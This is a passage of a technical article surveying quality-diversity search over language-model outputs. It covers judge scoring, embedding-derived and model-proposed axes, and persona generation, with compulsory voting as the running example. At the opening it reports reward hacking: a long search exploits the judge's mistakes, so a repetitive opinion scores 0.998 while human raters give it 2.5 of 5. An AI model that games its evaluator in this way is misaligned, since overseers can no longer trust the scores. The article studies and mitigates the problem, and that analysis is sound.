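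The texts suggest that one reason is reward hacking, in which a long search keeps selecting for the highest scores and can end up exploiting the judge's mistakes. One elite near the middle of the axis said three times that the writer would rather eat scrambled eggs for breakfast than vegetables. The judge gave it 0.998 for quality, while the annotators gave it 2.5 out of 5. The fixed prompt's opinions all got 5 out of 5 from the annotators, but the judge scored them lower, between 0.905 and 0.991. Across the whole study, the judge's quality scores rose with people's ratings up to about 0.995, but above that, higher scores no longer corresponded to higher ratings.

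A developer could limit the damage by treating all quality scores above some ceiling as ties. Bradley and colleagues also improved results by changing how the search varies texts. When they replaced only one of the prompt's three examples at a time, the human QD score for opinions rose from 0.617 to 0.739.

The judge was better at sorting texts into categories than at scoring them. It agreed with an individual annotator's category 73% of the time, the same rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. Where both annotators agreed, the judge matched them on 82% of texts, and on 95% once neutral texts were left out, so most of the difficulty was around the middle of the scale. Some texts that the judge scored at about 0.95 seemed neutral to one of the annotators. These figures cover three broad categories, so they can't show whether a reader would notice a difference between neighbouring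 bins among the 20.

### Does sentiment measure stance or tone?

Sentiment is close to stance for a question of taste, such as whether someone likes vegetables, but it is a poorer measure of stance on whether people should eat more of them. The table summarises four elites from the search with equal bins, whose bins are numbered from 0 (most negative) to 19 (most positive).

| Opinion | Bin |
|---|---|
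| People need more vegetables to get enough vitamin A, but they taste awful. | 5 |
| Eating vegetables is a good idea for people's health, but they aren't very tasty. | 10 |
| Vegetables are a healthy way to get vitamin K, but they taste bland. | 15 |
| Vegetables are a great source of vitamins, but they are a little boring. | 19 |

All four writers think that vegetables are healthy and unpleasant to eat. They differ mainly in how strongly they complain, from "awful" to "a little boring". The first writer is the only one who says outright that people need to eat more vegetables, yet that opinion is on the negative half of the axis, which is the wrong side for a stance axis on that question.

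But emotional language doesn't explain every placement. The search for quality alone produced an exuberant text that began "I love vegetables and fruit!" and a flat statement by a vegetarian that vegetables are delicious and healthy. The judge put the exuberant text in bin 13 and the flat one in bin 19. The exuberant writer also disliked meat and eggs, which may have lowered the score. The axis seems to mix the position taken, the writer's enjoyment and the strength of the wording, but these texts differ in too many ways to show how much each contributes.

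The same confusion could arise with compulsory voting. Someone might write, "Queuing at a polling station is a miserable way to spend a Sunday, but the law should make us all do it." A judge asked about sentiment could easily call this negative. Asking the judge whether the writer wants the law would lead it to classify the answer correctly, as support.

### Poems in named bins

For poems, Bradley and colleagues used a grid of named categories, with five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). GPT-4 picked the closest genre and tone for each poem and rated its quality from 1 to 10, so the 25 cells could total at most 250 points. Each run had 200 iterations, an average of eight per cell.

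| Method | QD score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search, rewriting stored poems in a different genre and tone | 130 | 118–145 |
| Rewriting one seed poem repeatedly | 99 | 72–117 |
| Requesting a poem, with no genre or tone given | 76 | 67–85 |

If the average elite scored 8.5, the search filled about 15 cells and the plain requests filled about nine. The search missed limericks, among other poems. The rewriting prompt didn't specify which different genre and tone to use, so GPT-4 had no information about which cells were empty.

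Bradley and colleagues then named a random genre and tone in each rewriting request, and the search could fill all 25 cells. But requesting a new poem of a random genre and tone each time, without using stored poems, did about equally well. With the March version of GPT-4, the search had done better, leaving three cells empty while direct requests left more. For an archive with named stances and values, a developer should try direct requests for each cell before running a full search. Rewriting is still useful when the new text should keep something from the old one, such as a poem's imagery.

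Forcing a choice between named bins can also make coverage look better than it is. GPT-4 labelled one three-line poem a romantic sonnet, although a sonnet has 14 lines, and rated it 7 out of 10. The list of five genres had no option for poems that fitted none of them.

### Scoring a named axis with embeddings

Bradley and colleagues also tried using embeddings instead of a judge to score texts on a hand-written axis. They compared each opinion's vector with the vectors of two phrases, one describing a positive opinion piece about vegetables and the other a negative one. The nearer phrase determined which side of the axis the opinion fell on. For quality, they measured how close the text was to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

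The search soon found texts that were little more than copies of this phrase, and annotators gave them the lowest possible rating. Over four versions of the search, the human QD score averaged 0.37 with embeddings and 0.63 with the judge. In the project's earlier blog post, also called *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, embeddings also measured the quality of generated reviews of the film *Die Hard*, with a similar result. The search reached a QD score of 136 on a grid of 400 cells, compared with 42 for a simple baseline, but one of the stored "reviews" read "This is review for the movie Die Hard."

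These failures are mainly evidence against using embeddings to measure quality. The vegetable experiment switched to embeddings for both quality and the axis at once, so we can't tell how much harm the axis did. Agreement with annotators about a text's category averaged 68% with embeddings and 78% with the judge, but embeddings did better in two of the four versions. Each average is based on only 20 texts, five from each version.

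### Adding an axis halfway through

A developer who is unsure about a second axis can start without it. Bradley and colleagues tested this with stories, using genre and type of ending as the axes. Some searches used both axes from the start, while others began with one and added the second after 1,000 of 2,000 iterations.

Adding the second axis later raised coverage and QD score on the two-axis grid well above those of a search that never added it, and nearly to those of a search that used both axes throughout. Its best story was also more often the better one when compared with the best from the search that began with both axes. Because the grid had fewer cells at first, the search used more of its early iterations to improve stories instead of filling empty cells.

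Switching from one axis to the other halfway through was less reliable. Switching from ending to genre helped, but switching from genre to ending made no noticeable difference.

An archive on compulsory voting could start with stance and add value emphasis later. The developer should save the answers that lose during the first half of the search, because an argument from duty that lost to one from equality might fill its own cell once values become an axis. In the experiment, people chose the second axis beforehand. Bradley and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose one during the search, but they didn't test that.

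### High scores on poor axes

Bradley and colleagues also tried five other axes for the spy stories, with one run each. The maximum QD score was 20.

| Axis | QD score | What the stories were like |
|---|---|---|
| Spy as hero to politician as hero | 19.6 | often left out the other character |
| Historical to science fiction | 18.9 | the historical ones were not clearly historical |
| For adults to for children | 17.7 | clearly different in theme |
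| Third person to first person | 16.6 | clearly different in narration |
| Poetic to formal | 12.7 | few poetic ones, mostly poor |

The axis with the highest score, "hero spy against hero politician", filled every bin. But the easiest way to make one character the hero was to leave out the other, even though the task was to write about both and anyone who requested such a story would expect them to meet. An axis for the voting question that ran from "helps the poor" to "burdens people who don't want to vote" could likewise fill its bins with answers that mention only one group.

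The poetic axis had the lowest QD score. The writing model was weak at poetic prose and had no poetic examples in its prompt, so a better model might fill the poetic cells. The QD score measures how well a search filled the chosen cells, so it can't show whether those cells were a good choice.

Scores based on hand-written axes can also miss variety that people would care about. In a small programming test, Bradley and colleagues requested programs that sort a list of numbers, using a nine-cell grid for readability and efficiency. The search and plain repeated requests each filled six cells, with QD scores of 47 and 43. But 53% of the programs from the search used something other than bubble sort, a simple and slow method, compared with 5% of those from plain requests. The sorting method wasn't an axis, so this difference barely affected the scores.

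A recent study in genetics tested the choice of axes more directly. Medina and Benton (2026), in *Motif Diversity in Human Liver ChIP-seq Data Using MAP-Elites*, searched for motifs, which are short DNA patterns that a protein attaches to. They used three pairs of descriptors and kept the quality function, the 400-cell grid and the number of evaluations the same. The pairs were:

- how specific a motif is, and how many of the DNA sequences contain it
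- how much of it consists of the letters G and C, and how variable each position is
- how many sequences contain it, and how strong its best matches are

The three archives had similar coverage. With the first pair of axes, the good motifs clustered among those found in many sequences, while with the second they formed a ridge of patterns rich in G and C with little variation. The second archive had the highest average quality, at 0.745 compared with 0.464 and 0.458 for the others. When Medina and Benton looked up the motifs in a database, the second archive's best motif was the closest of the three to the protein's known pattern.

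Coverage alone gives no reason to prefer the second pair. The study used one data set, split into five parts with one run on each, and Medina and Benton acknowledge that some of the descriptors may be related. The design is still useful for answer archives. A developer could run the same search on the voting question with several sets of axes and compare the results on a measure that none of the sets includes.

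### Later searches and an outside check

Later work has come close to searching over opinions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved strategies for debates between language models. The prompt assigned each debater a position on a reading-comprehension question, and a judge then decided which position seemed right. The search therefore varied how the models argued but not which stance they took. No published search seems to have used stance, value emphasis and tone together as axes on a political question.

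*Diverse Prompts* (2025) applied MAP-Elites to the instructions people give language models. It reported the share of the grid covered by all prompts and the share covered by those that scored above 55% on their task. On one logic task, all prompts together covered most of the grid, but those above 55% covered only 20% of it. An answer archive should report both figures, because total coverage counts a poor answer in a rare cell as a success.

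For political questions, the nearest thing to the geneticists' database is a collection of arguments that people have made. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by language models with human essays in the same debates. Given only the question, the models repeatedly gave the same hedged main argument. When asked for more varied answers, they produced some more of the human arguments, but rarely the distinctive ones, along with arguments that none of the human writers had made. A developer could compare sets of axes by counting how many of the human arguments appear in the archive built with each set. Arguments missing from the human collection would need to be judged separately, because they could be either good or bizarre.

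## Axes derived from embeddings and similarity judgments

Hand-written axes can leave out differences that matter, as the axes for comparing sorting programs left out the sorting method. Software can instead look for the main differences among the answers, either from the texts alone or with the help of people's judgments of which texts are alike.

### Finding axes without human judgments

For the voting question, a program could derive axes from the texts alone as follows:

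1. A language model writes a few hundred answers.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of, say, 768 numbers.
3. The program reduces each vector to two or three numbers, for example by principal component analysis, as Polis does with votes.
4. It divides this smaller space into cells and runs the search, placing each new answer by its reduced vector.
5. From time to time, it repeats step 3 with the answers now in the archive.

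Step 3 has to reduce the number of dimensions because, as Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out, a space with many dimensions has either too many cells or very large ones.

The best-known version of this recipe is AURORA, which Antoine Cully introduced for robots in 2019. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) tested an improved version on three simulated tasks. AURORA compresses the raw data a robot records. In one task, a robot arm pushes a puck, and the data are 50 successive puck positions. A conventional search would describe each attempt by where the puck ended up, so it would keep only one of two routes to the same spot. AURORA compresses the whole route and can keep both. A lone stance axis has the same limitation as the conventional search, because it ignores how an answer reaches its conclusion.

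Grillotti and Cully report that AURORA performed about as well as searches with hand-coded descriptors and produced behaviours that were new in more respects. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) sorted AURORA's archives by the hand-coded descriptors of several tasks and found variety in all of them. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) likewise found that AURORA with learned descriptors performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with predefined ones.

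These results favour derived axes, at least for robots. But in all three of Grillotti and Cully's tasks, the raw data was enough to work out the hand-coded descriptor, whereas an embedding may represent an answer's stance only weakly.

### When stored answers move

AURORA retrains its encoder, which compresses the data, on the solutions in the archive. It retrains less often as the run goes on, for example at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150. Retraining changes the whole descriptor space, so AURORA must recalculate the position of every stored solution.

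A fixed grid doesn't suit a space that keeps changing. AURORA instead accepts a new solution if it is far enough from its nearest neighbour, and adjusts the required distance to keep the archive near a target size:

new threshold = old threshold × (1 + *K* × (number stored − target number))

With a target of 60 answers and *K* = 0.01, an archive of 70 would raise the threshold by 10%. AURORA also periodically empties the archive and tries to add each solution back under the current threshold, which excludes some of them.

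An answer archive could therefore drop a text whose wording hasn't changed. Suppose two arguments against compulsory voting are far apart because only one mentions fines. If the retrained encoder gives less weight to fines, the two move closer together and the archive may drop one. A developer can guard against this by logging every answer evaluated and refilling the archive from the log after each update. The log takes up almost no storage for two thousand short texts. Coverage figures from before and after an update still can't be compared, because they refer to different spaces.

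### Asking people which items are alike

Unsupervised methods find the largest differences among the current solutions, which may not be the ones people care about. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use similarity judgments to correct this. A person sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A program then reduces each item's features to a point *z* in a small space, and adjusts the reduction to minimise

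loss = max(0, *m* + distance(*z₁*, *z₂*) − distance(*z₁*, *z₃*))

Here *z₂* is the item that the person judged more similar to *z₁*, and *m* is a margin chosen beforehand. If *m* is 0.5, the similar pair is 0.4 apart and the third item is 0.6 away, the loss is 0.3. Training pulls the similar pair together and pushes the third item away until the distances differ by at least 0.5.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm and a robot in a maze, where the positions they reach make good hand-designed axes. They simulated the human judgments from these positions, using 1,000 judgments for the arm and 200 for the maze. One version learned its axes from random solutions before the search. The full version spread the same number of judgments over four rounds, so that later rounds covered better solutions. The table shows QD scores on the hand-designed grid.

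| Axes used in the search | Arm, all solutions found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned from judgments in four rounds | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Learned from judgments before the search | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| AURORA, best of four versions | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

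The four-round version found nearly as much as the search with hand-designed axes, but kept much less of it in its final archive. When two solutions from different hand-designed cells fall into the same learned cell, the search discards one. A developer who logs every answer could recover the discarded ones by later sorting the whole log into a grid with named axes.

AURORA did much worse here than in Grillotti and Cully's tests, perhaps partly because Ding and colleagues put its descriptors on a fixed 50 × 50 grid, without the adaptive threshold.

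One experiment used a task with no obvious axes, generating images from prompts such as "an image of a bear in a national park". The axes were learned from 10,000 similarity judgments, supplied by a model trained on human ones. People compared the archive's images with the best-matching images from an equal number of random attempts. They found the archive's images more diverse in 66.7% of comparisons and the random ones more diverse in 24.8%. They preferred the archive's images in 58.4% and the random ones in 31.9%. The learned axes mixed attributes, though. Along one of them, the bears got smaller and the landscape also changed from land to water.

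The paper has no test on text, where people may disagree about what "alike" means. Suppose raters see "Yes, because everyone should count equally" and must choose between "Yes, because voting is a duty" and "No, because fines burden people unequally". Some will match the answers by stance and others by value. Let *p* be the share who choose by stance, and let *g* be how much farther away the program places the answer they reject. The average loss is then

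*p* × max(0, *m* − *g*) + (1 − *p*) × max(0, *m* + *g*)

If *p* is above one half but below 1, this is lowest at *g* = *m*. So if the program can place the three answers freely, a 51% majority produces the same gap as a 99% majority, and the minority's idea of similarity has no effect on the result.

Ding and colleagues tested random errors. Flipping 5% of the judgments made little difference, and with 20% flipped, the four-round version still beat the version that learned beforehand from perfect judgments. But a split between stance and value is not random. It would be better to ask raters separately which answer takes the more similar position and which rests on the more similar value, and train one axis on each set of judgments. The developer would then name the axes, and raters' judgments would determine the distances along them. Checking how accurately each axis predicts held-back judgments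 would show whether more are needed, since this accuracy rose with the QD score in the robot-arm test.

### AutoQD's guarantee and its limits for text

*AutoQD* derives axes whose distances come with a mathematical guarantee. It applies to policies, the rules by which a simulated robot chooses its actions. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. Under standard assumptions, two policies that behave differently have different occupancy measures. The method has four steps:

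1. Run each policy several times and record the situations and actions.
2. Turn each recorded pair into *D* numbers with random cosine functions, and average them into one vector per policy.
3. Apply principal component analysis to these vectors, giving better policies more weight, and keep a few directions as axes.
4. Search with these axes, and repeat step 3 on a schedule as the archive grows.

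The guarantee covers the distance between two averages from step 2. This distance approximates the maximum mean discrepancy between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only if the measures are identical. The probability that the approximation error exceeds any given size falls exponentially as the number of samples and *D* increase.

On six robot-control tasks, AutoQD had a higher QD score on the experts' grid than a search that used the experts' axes. The lead was 24% for a simulated cheetah and more than threefold for one two-legged walker, though these figures are averages of only three runs per task. Many of the cheetah's gaits were slow slides, and on another walking task the axes overemphasised the feet and missed gaits that lift the legs. So even accurate distances don't ensure that the few directions kept in step 3 are the useful ones.

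The guarantee doesn't carry over to answers in a useful form. We could treat a language model as a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. The theorem would then let us compare two ways of writing, such as two prompts sampled many times, but in an archive we compare single answers, each only one sample. The method also needs situations and actions as numerical vectors, so someone would first have to choose an embedding for the words, and the guarantee can't show that the embedding is a good one.

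Even a perfect estimate of the distance between two answers could fail to reflect a change of stance. Suppose we represent a 50-word answer by the average of its word vectors, each of length 1. Replacing one word moves the average by at most 2/50 = 0.04, but replacing "always" with "never" can reverse the answer's position.

Giving better solutions more weight is easy to do with text too, but if the judge slightly prefers measured prose, forceful answers get less weight and the program is less likely to find a tone axis.

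### Two searches over text in 2026

Two systems from 2026 use embeddings to organise archives of text. The first, QD-LLM, appeared in May in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*. It places eight adjustable vectors in front of the task, and these influence a language model much as extra words would. The search varies these vectors, about 32,000 numbers in all, and leaves the model unchanged.

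QD-LLM embeds each text and reduces the embedding to two coordinates on fixed axes. It fits this reduction once, on 1,000 sample texts per task, so the coordinates of stored texts never change. However, the coordinates can only reflect differences that are common in the sample. QD-LLM also adds named features, which for stories are sentiment, formality and readability.

On stories, QD-LLM reached a QD score of 63.3, compared with 44.8 for the method of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. The researchers tested the contribution of the axes only on programming problems, where the full system scored 26.3, embedding coordinates alone scored 21.4 and named features alone scored 19.2. These three scores are comparable only if the researchers sorted all the programs into the same grid.

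In the story task, the embedding coordinates and the named features shared only about 11% of their information. The coordinates were therefore a poor guide to a story's sentiment or formality, and a developer can't rely on them to vary an archive's tone. The result also suggests that wording doesn't always dominate an embedding, although reducing the embedding to two numbers discards a lot of information.

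The second system, from *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026), recommends choices and gives reasons for them, such as which company Disney should buy and why. It uses no cells. For each new recommendation, the program finds the three stored recommendations with the closest embeddings. A judge reads all four and decides whether the new one is novel. If it is, the program stores it. If not, the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour, without knowing which is new, and the program keeps the better one.

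Each run had 1,000 evaluations. Embedding diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between pairs, changed little after the first 100 or so evaluations, but the archives kept growing. The Disney archive grew from 10 entries to an average of 214 with the stronger writing model. Ishida and colleagues think the archives probably kept growing because the judge admitted distinct reasons within regions they already covered.

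Their explanation is plausible, but the judge may also have been too lenient. The diversity measure can't settle this, because the average distance between entries doesn't necessarily rise as an archive grows. Ten points split evenly between two places one unit apart have an average pairwise distance of 0.56, and 200 points split the same way have an average of 0.50. The average is the same whether the extra points are copies or new arguments that the embedding places at the same point. People would have to read a sample of the later entries to find out which they are.

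Each embedding covered the description of the company or customer as well as the reason for choosing it. Customer descriptions averaged 685 words, so they may have influenced the embeddings more than the reasons did. Diversity scores also depended on the embedding model. In a single run with another model, the diversity of the Disney archive was 0.52, compared with an average of 0.32 with the original model. The ranking of the three search methods by quality was less sensitive to the model, and the same method came first in all four areas tested.

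A developer could adapt the novelty check for the voting question by asking the judge whether an answer makes an argument that its neighbours lack. The developer would then not need to choose a grid. But the judge is shown only three neighbours, so it could admit a repeated argument if the original was worded differently enough not to be among them. This method also reserves no space for rare positions, so if 90% of the novel answers support compulsory voting, most of the archive will too.

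### Do embeddings separate yes from no?

The main objection to general embeddings is that they may place opposed answers to the same question close together, because the answers use much the same words. They may also place a short and a long answer far apart even when both take the same side.

Every answer to the voting question shares its topic, but that similarity alone doesn't hide stance, because principal component analysis subtracts the average vector before it looks for differences. Stance can be hidden when other features change the embedding more. Suppose that switching from yes to no moves an embedding by 0.4 in one direction, and switching from short to long moves it by 0.6 in another. A short "yes" is then closer to a short "no" than to a long "yes". If both features split the answers evenly, stance has a variance of 0.04 and length has a variance of 0.09, so the first axis will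 be length. Stance could still become the second axis, unless another feature, such as whether the answer mentions Australia, varies more.

Rare positions make this worse. If a share *p* of the answers is on one side and the two sides are a distance *d* apart, the variance due to stance is

*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*²

When 90% of answers are in favour, the stance variance in the example falls from 0.04 to 0.0144. A value that appears in only 4% of answers, roughly the rate for traditional answers in Zhang and colleagues' independent samples, has 15% of the variance it would have if answers were evenly split. Unsupervised axes therefore tend to miss the rare kinds of answer that an archive is supposed to collect.

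The objection is plausible but unproven for current embedding models, because these calculations use invented distances and the experiments provide little direct evidence about real ones. Neither QD-LLM nor QD-Rec tested whether embeddings separate opposed positions. In the vegetable experiment, embeddings matched people's categories somewhat less often than the judge did, but that axis measured sentiment.

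A developer can test it cheaply before the search:

1. Take 50 arguments about compulsory voting and write a short and a long version of each.
2. Reverse the stance of each version while changing as few other words as possible.
3. For each short original, check whether its embedding lies closer to the long version on the same side or to the short version on the other side.

If the same-side version is closer in nearly all cases, stance outweighs length in that embedding. If the opposed version is usually closer, the embedding needs some correction before it is suitable for a stance axis. The same test works for tone if forceful versions replace the long ones.

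### Making embeddings respond to stance

Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, such as "represent the position this answer takes on compulsory voting". Adding such an instruction is the easiest correction to try, and the test above would show whether it helps.

Training on stance is more direct. The developer could use Ding and colleagues' loss, with two answers on the same side as the similar pair and an opposed answer as the third item. If the similar pairs differ in length, tone and reasons, the program would learn to ignore those features. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* suggests this general approach, called contrastive training, for future work. However, the training requires stance labels for many answers. A judge that can supply those labels can also place answers on a stance axis directly, so training makes sense mainly when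 the developer wants a descriptor that takes less compute or gives finer distances than a few bins provide.

A third correction removes unwanted features. The average difference between the long and short versions of the same answers gives a direction for length. If *u* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the corrected embedding is

*x′* = *x* − (*x* · *u*)*u*

Removing a feature's direction from the embeddings also removes part of the stance signal if that direction overlaps with the stance direction. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the stance difference shrinks to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its former size. The developer also has to know which features to remove, and for some questions it isn't clear whether a feature is noise. Length, for example, may be irrelevant to debaters but useful to readers who want detailed explanations.

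Robotics researchers have faced the same problem of irrelevant variety. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) kept the learned space but changed the measure of diversity so that the archive held more solutions near areas of interest for the task. For an answer archive, someone would have to choose those areas. All these corrections therefore depend on a person deciding which differences count, and unsupervised axes were meant to avoid that decision.

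### Using derived axes alongside named ones

The strongest argument for derived axes is that they can reveal differences nobody planned for. On the voting question, answers in favour might divide into those about who turns out and those about how parties campaign, a difference in neither stance nor value. Results from AURORA and AutoQD show that such variety can be real and useful in robotics.

Named axes are easier to scrutinise than derived ones because a critic can see when one side has more bins, and the developer can correct the imbalance. In a derived space, one side may get less room because the model wrote fewer answers for it, and there are no labels to show this. The developer could have a judge label the finished archive by stance and count the answers on each side, but this check would need a named axis.

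Adding derived regions to a named grid, somewhat as QD-LLM does, would combine the two, but four regions would turn the 60-cell voting grid into 240 cells and cut the average number of attempts per cell from 33 to about eight. Searching with named axes and using embeddings afterwards to inspect the log would take fewer attempts. For each cell, a program could pick out the answers farthest from the elite, including those that lost, and a person could judge whether they make different arguments or only differ in wording. If the same difference turns up in many cells, the developer can give it a name and a bin, and refill the new cells from the log.

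## Axes proposed by language models

A language model, unlike an embedding, can propose named axes, and it can do so before the search has produced any answers.

### A procedure, tried on compulsory voting

A developer could go about it as follows:

1. Give a model the question and ask for dimensions on which reasonable answers differ, with a sample answer for each end. Repeat this in fresh conversations and with other models.
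2. Merge duplicates. Similar names don't prove that two axes are the same, so have a judge sort 50 answers by each axis, and merge those that sort them alike.
3. Write a definition for each bin, with a rule for answers that fit two bins and a label for those that fit none.
4. Have two judges label 100 sample answers, including some written by people. Reject an axis if the judges often disagree, or if even the human answers nearly all land in one bin.

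For the voting question, the first step might produce proposals like these, which are invented.

| Proposed axis | Bins | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral basis | freedom, duty, fairness | merge with value emphasis |
| Trust in government | high, low | reject, because few short answers reveal it |
| Kind of support | principle, statistics, experience abroad | test on sample answers |
| Who bears the burden | citizens, government, parties, nobody named | test on sample answers |

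The last axis, who has to act, separates answers that share a stance, value emphasis and tone. One supporter of compulsory voting might write, "The poor vote less, so they count for less. If each of us gives up an hour, everyone will have an equal say." Another might write, "The poor vote less, so they count for less. If the law makes everyone vote, the government will have to put a polling station within everyone's reach." Both answers are measured and rest on equality, but the first gives the work to citizens and the second gives it to the government. Someone who doubts that the government would pay for more polling stations can object only to the second. Schwartz's values and the moral foundations don't capture this difference because they classify what an argument appeals to.

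Adding these four bins as another axis would quadruple the 60-cell grid. If they replaced the three tones instead, the grid would have 80 cells, and 2,000 attempts would average 25 per cell.

### Spreading simulated people over proposed axes

The most developed use of model-proposed axes comes from work on simulating people, not on opinions. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) wanted to create populations of fictional people, or personas, that cover the whole range of possible attitudes in a given setting, including rare ones.

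The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write 50 questionnaires. They gave it four established psychological questionnaires as examples. For each new questionnaire, the model expanded a short topic description, proposed two or three axes, and wrote statements for each axis with a five-point scale of agreement. The topics ranged from the gig economy in London to Viking warriors' beliefs about Valhalla. The axes for a questionnaire about elderly villagers in Japan were community cohesion, technology adoption and adherence to tradition. The researchers used 30 questionnaires for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing.

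A program then created the personas:

1. It takes the description, the axes and the number of personas wanted.
2. A language model sketches the personas one after another and decides where each belongs on the axes.
3. The model expands all the sketches into full descriptions in parallel.
4. Each persona answers the questionnaire in a simulation, without remembering its earlier answers.
5. The average of its answers on each axis gives its position.

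Paglieri and colleagues improved this program with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the better versions. Over 500 iterations, candidate programs each produced 25 personas per questionnaire, and six metrics scored the results:

- coverage, the share of random points in the space that lie close to some persona
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas
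- the distance between the two closest personas
- the average distance between personas
- the size of the largest empty region
- how far the personas' distribution departs from an even spread

The researchers measure coverage by closeness rather than by cells, and they set the threshold for "close" so that an evenly spread population of the same size would cover about 99% of the space.

The table compares the best evolved program with four alternatives. For the "diversity prompt", Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the starting program once to make it more diverse. Nemotron is a fixed collection of 100,000 personas based on United States demographics. The last column compares 100 personas with 1,000 real people who answered a standard personality questionnaire, and shows how much of the range of the people's answers the personas covered.

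| Method | Coverage, training | Coverage, test | Real people's range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.72 | 0.82 | 62.9% |
| Nemotron personas | 0.56 | 0.73 | 51.5% |
| Diversity prompt | 0.68 | 0.65 | 54.1% |
| Personas built from childhood memories | 0.45 | 0.49 | 44.0% |
| Name only | 0.37 | 0.44 | 28.1% |

The evolved program led on both sets of questionnaires, but its lead over the diversity prompt was 0.04 in training and 0.17 in the test, so ten test questionnaires are too few to measure the gain precisely. When the researchers repeated the test with 100 personas instead of 25, the average distance between Nemotron personas fell from 2.56 to 0.90. This is puzzling because that average should hardly depend on sample size for random samples from the same collection.

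A search for variety could score well by producing absurd personas, so Paglieri and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of them. The models rated 93.0 to 99.2% realistic. On a personality questionnaire, 98% of the evolved personas fell within the range of real people's answers. The second check is stronger because it uses human data, but psychologists designed the questionnaire's axes, so it doesn't show whether real people differ along the axes that Gemini proposed.

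The study took those axes as given. The program received them as input, and the metrics measured variety along the same axes, so a badly chosen axis could have scored as well as a good one. Some persona descriptions even state their scores. One persona, a former electrician in a questionnaire about job losses from AI, puts his own "AGI Threat Appraisal" at 0.91. When a language model plays him and answers questions about that threat, its answers partly measure whether it can follow a stated number. An archive avoids this problem if its judge sees only the finished answer.

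Paglieri and colleagues also had personas tell jokes and argue after a car crash. The simpler methods mostly produced polite, cooperative drivers, while the evolved personas varied more and sometimes lost their tempers. So some of the variety carried over to free text, although the researchers call their embedding-based measures of it noisy.

### Choosing, revising and combining axes

*VISPA* selects values from a fixed pool of 31, which includes Schwartz's ten, several moral theories and concepts such as honour and ubuntu. For each scenario, a small language model scores how relevant each value is, and the system keeps the top six. The developer decides what is in the pool, so the system can't discover a value that nobody listed.

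An experiment on health scenarios compared the six selected values with six random ones and with Schwartz's ten. Averaged over six models, the final responses covered 36.7% of the reference values with the selected values, 34.7% with the random ones and 36.3% with Schwartz's ten. Selection improved coverage only slightly over random choice, but the six selected values covered about as much as Schwartz's ten, which would help an archive with a limited budget.

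The selected values can also be too general. One scenario involved destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The reference values were protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. *VISPA* selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. Most of these could apply to almost any moral dilemma, and none concerns property or the environment, which make this scenario distinctive.

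In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), by contrast, the list of axes changes during a search for more realistic simulated customers. These customers test AI agents that handle tasks such as returns and flight changes. A program gives each customer a personality by switching behavioural axes on or off. The initial axes were terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A language model rewrites the program, including the list of axes, and the search favours versions whose conversations resemble those of real customers and cover more of the range of human behaviour. The new axes included "information velocity" and assertiveness, which led simulated customers to send details in fragments or push back against the agent.

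Sixteen annotators judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4% of the time, against 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the standard simulator. These axes have better support than those in *Persona Generators*, because the search could reject an axis that made conversations less like human ones. But the axes describe how customers communicate, while the customers' goals stay fixed, so the experiment is more relevant to tone than to stance or values. A similar search for the voting question would need a large collection of arguments written by people.

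A system can also deal with doubtful proposals by keeping several of them. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* calls choosing the best descriptor in one attempt "tricky". Its method asks GPT-4o for four moments in a robot's movement, such as first contact with a mug, and four quantities to measure, such as the gripper's position. Asking for all four at once helps avoid duplicates. Pairing each moment with each quantity gives 16 descriptors, each with its own grid. Every new movement competes in all 16 grids, and the search picks parents from all of them.

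The researchers then sorted the successful movements into a grid designed by experts. For grasping a mug, movements found with the 16 descriptors filled an average of 376 cells, those found with one descriptor proposed by the model filled 141, and those found with the experts' own descriptor filled 6. For sliding a mug, an easier task, the figures were 141, 138 and 110, so the extra descriptors made little difference. The 16-descriptor method also picked the best of three quality functions, which may account for part of its lead. The researchers expect the experts' descriptor to overtake the one proposed by the model in longer runs.

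For the voting question, a developer could use three small grids that combine stance with values, stance with tone and stance with burden. The grids would have 20, 15 and 20 cells, or 55 in total, compared with 240 for a single grid with all four axes. A new answer could qualify for a place in any of the three. The judge would have to label every answer on four axes, and the archive could still lack, say, a forceful argument from duty, because no grid combines values with tone.

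### Reading axes off existing texts

*VibeCheck* (2024) has a language model propose axes by comparing real texts, rather than from the question alone without seeing any answers. The texts are outputs of different language models, and the axes are qualitative differences between them, or "vibes". In the standard setup, a model proposes differences over three rounds, with 20 sample prompts per round. The program then selects the ten that best reveal which of the compared models wrote a text.

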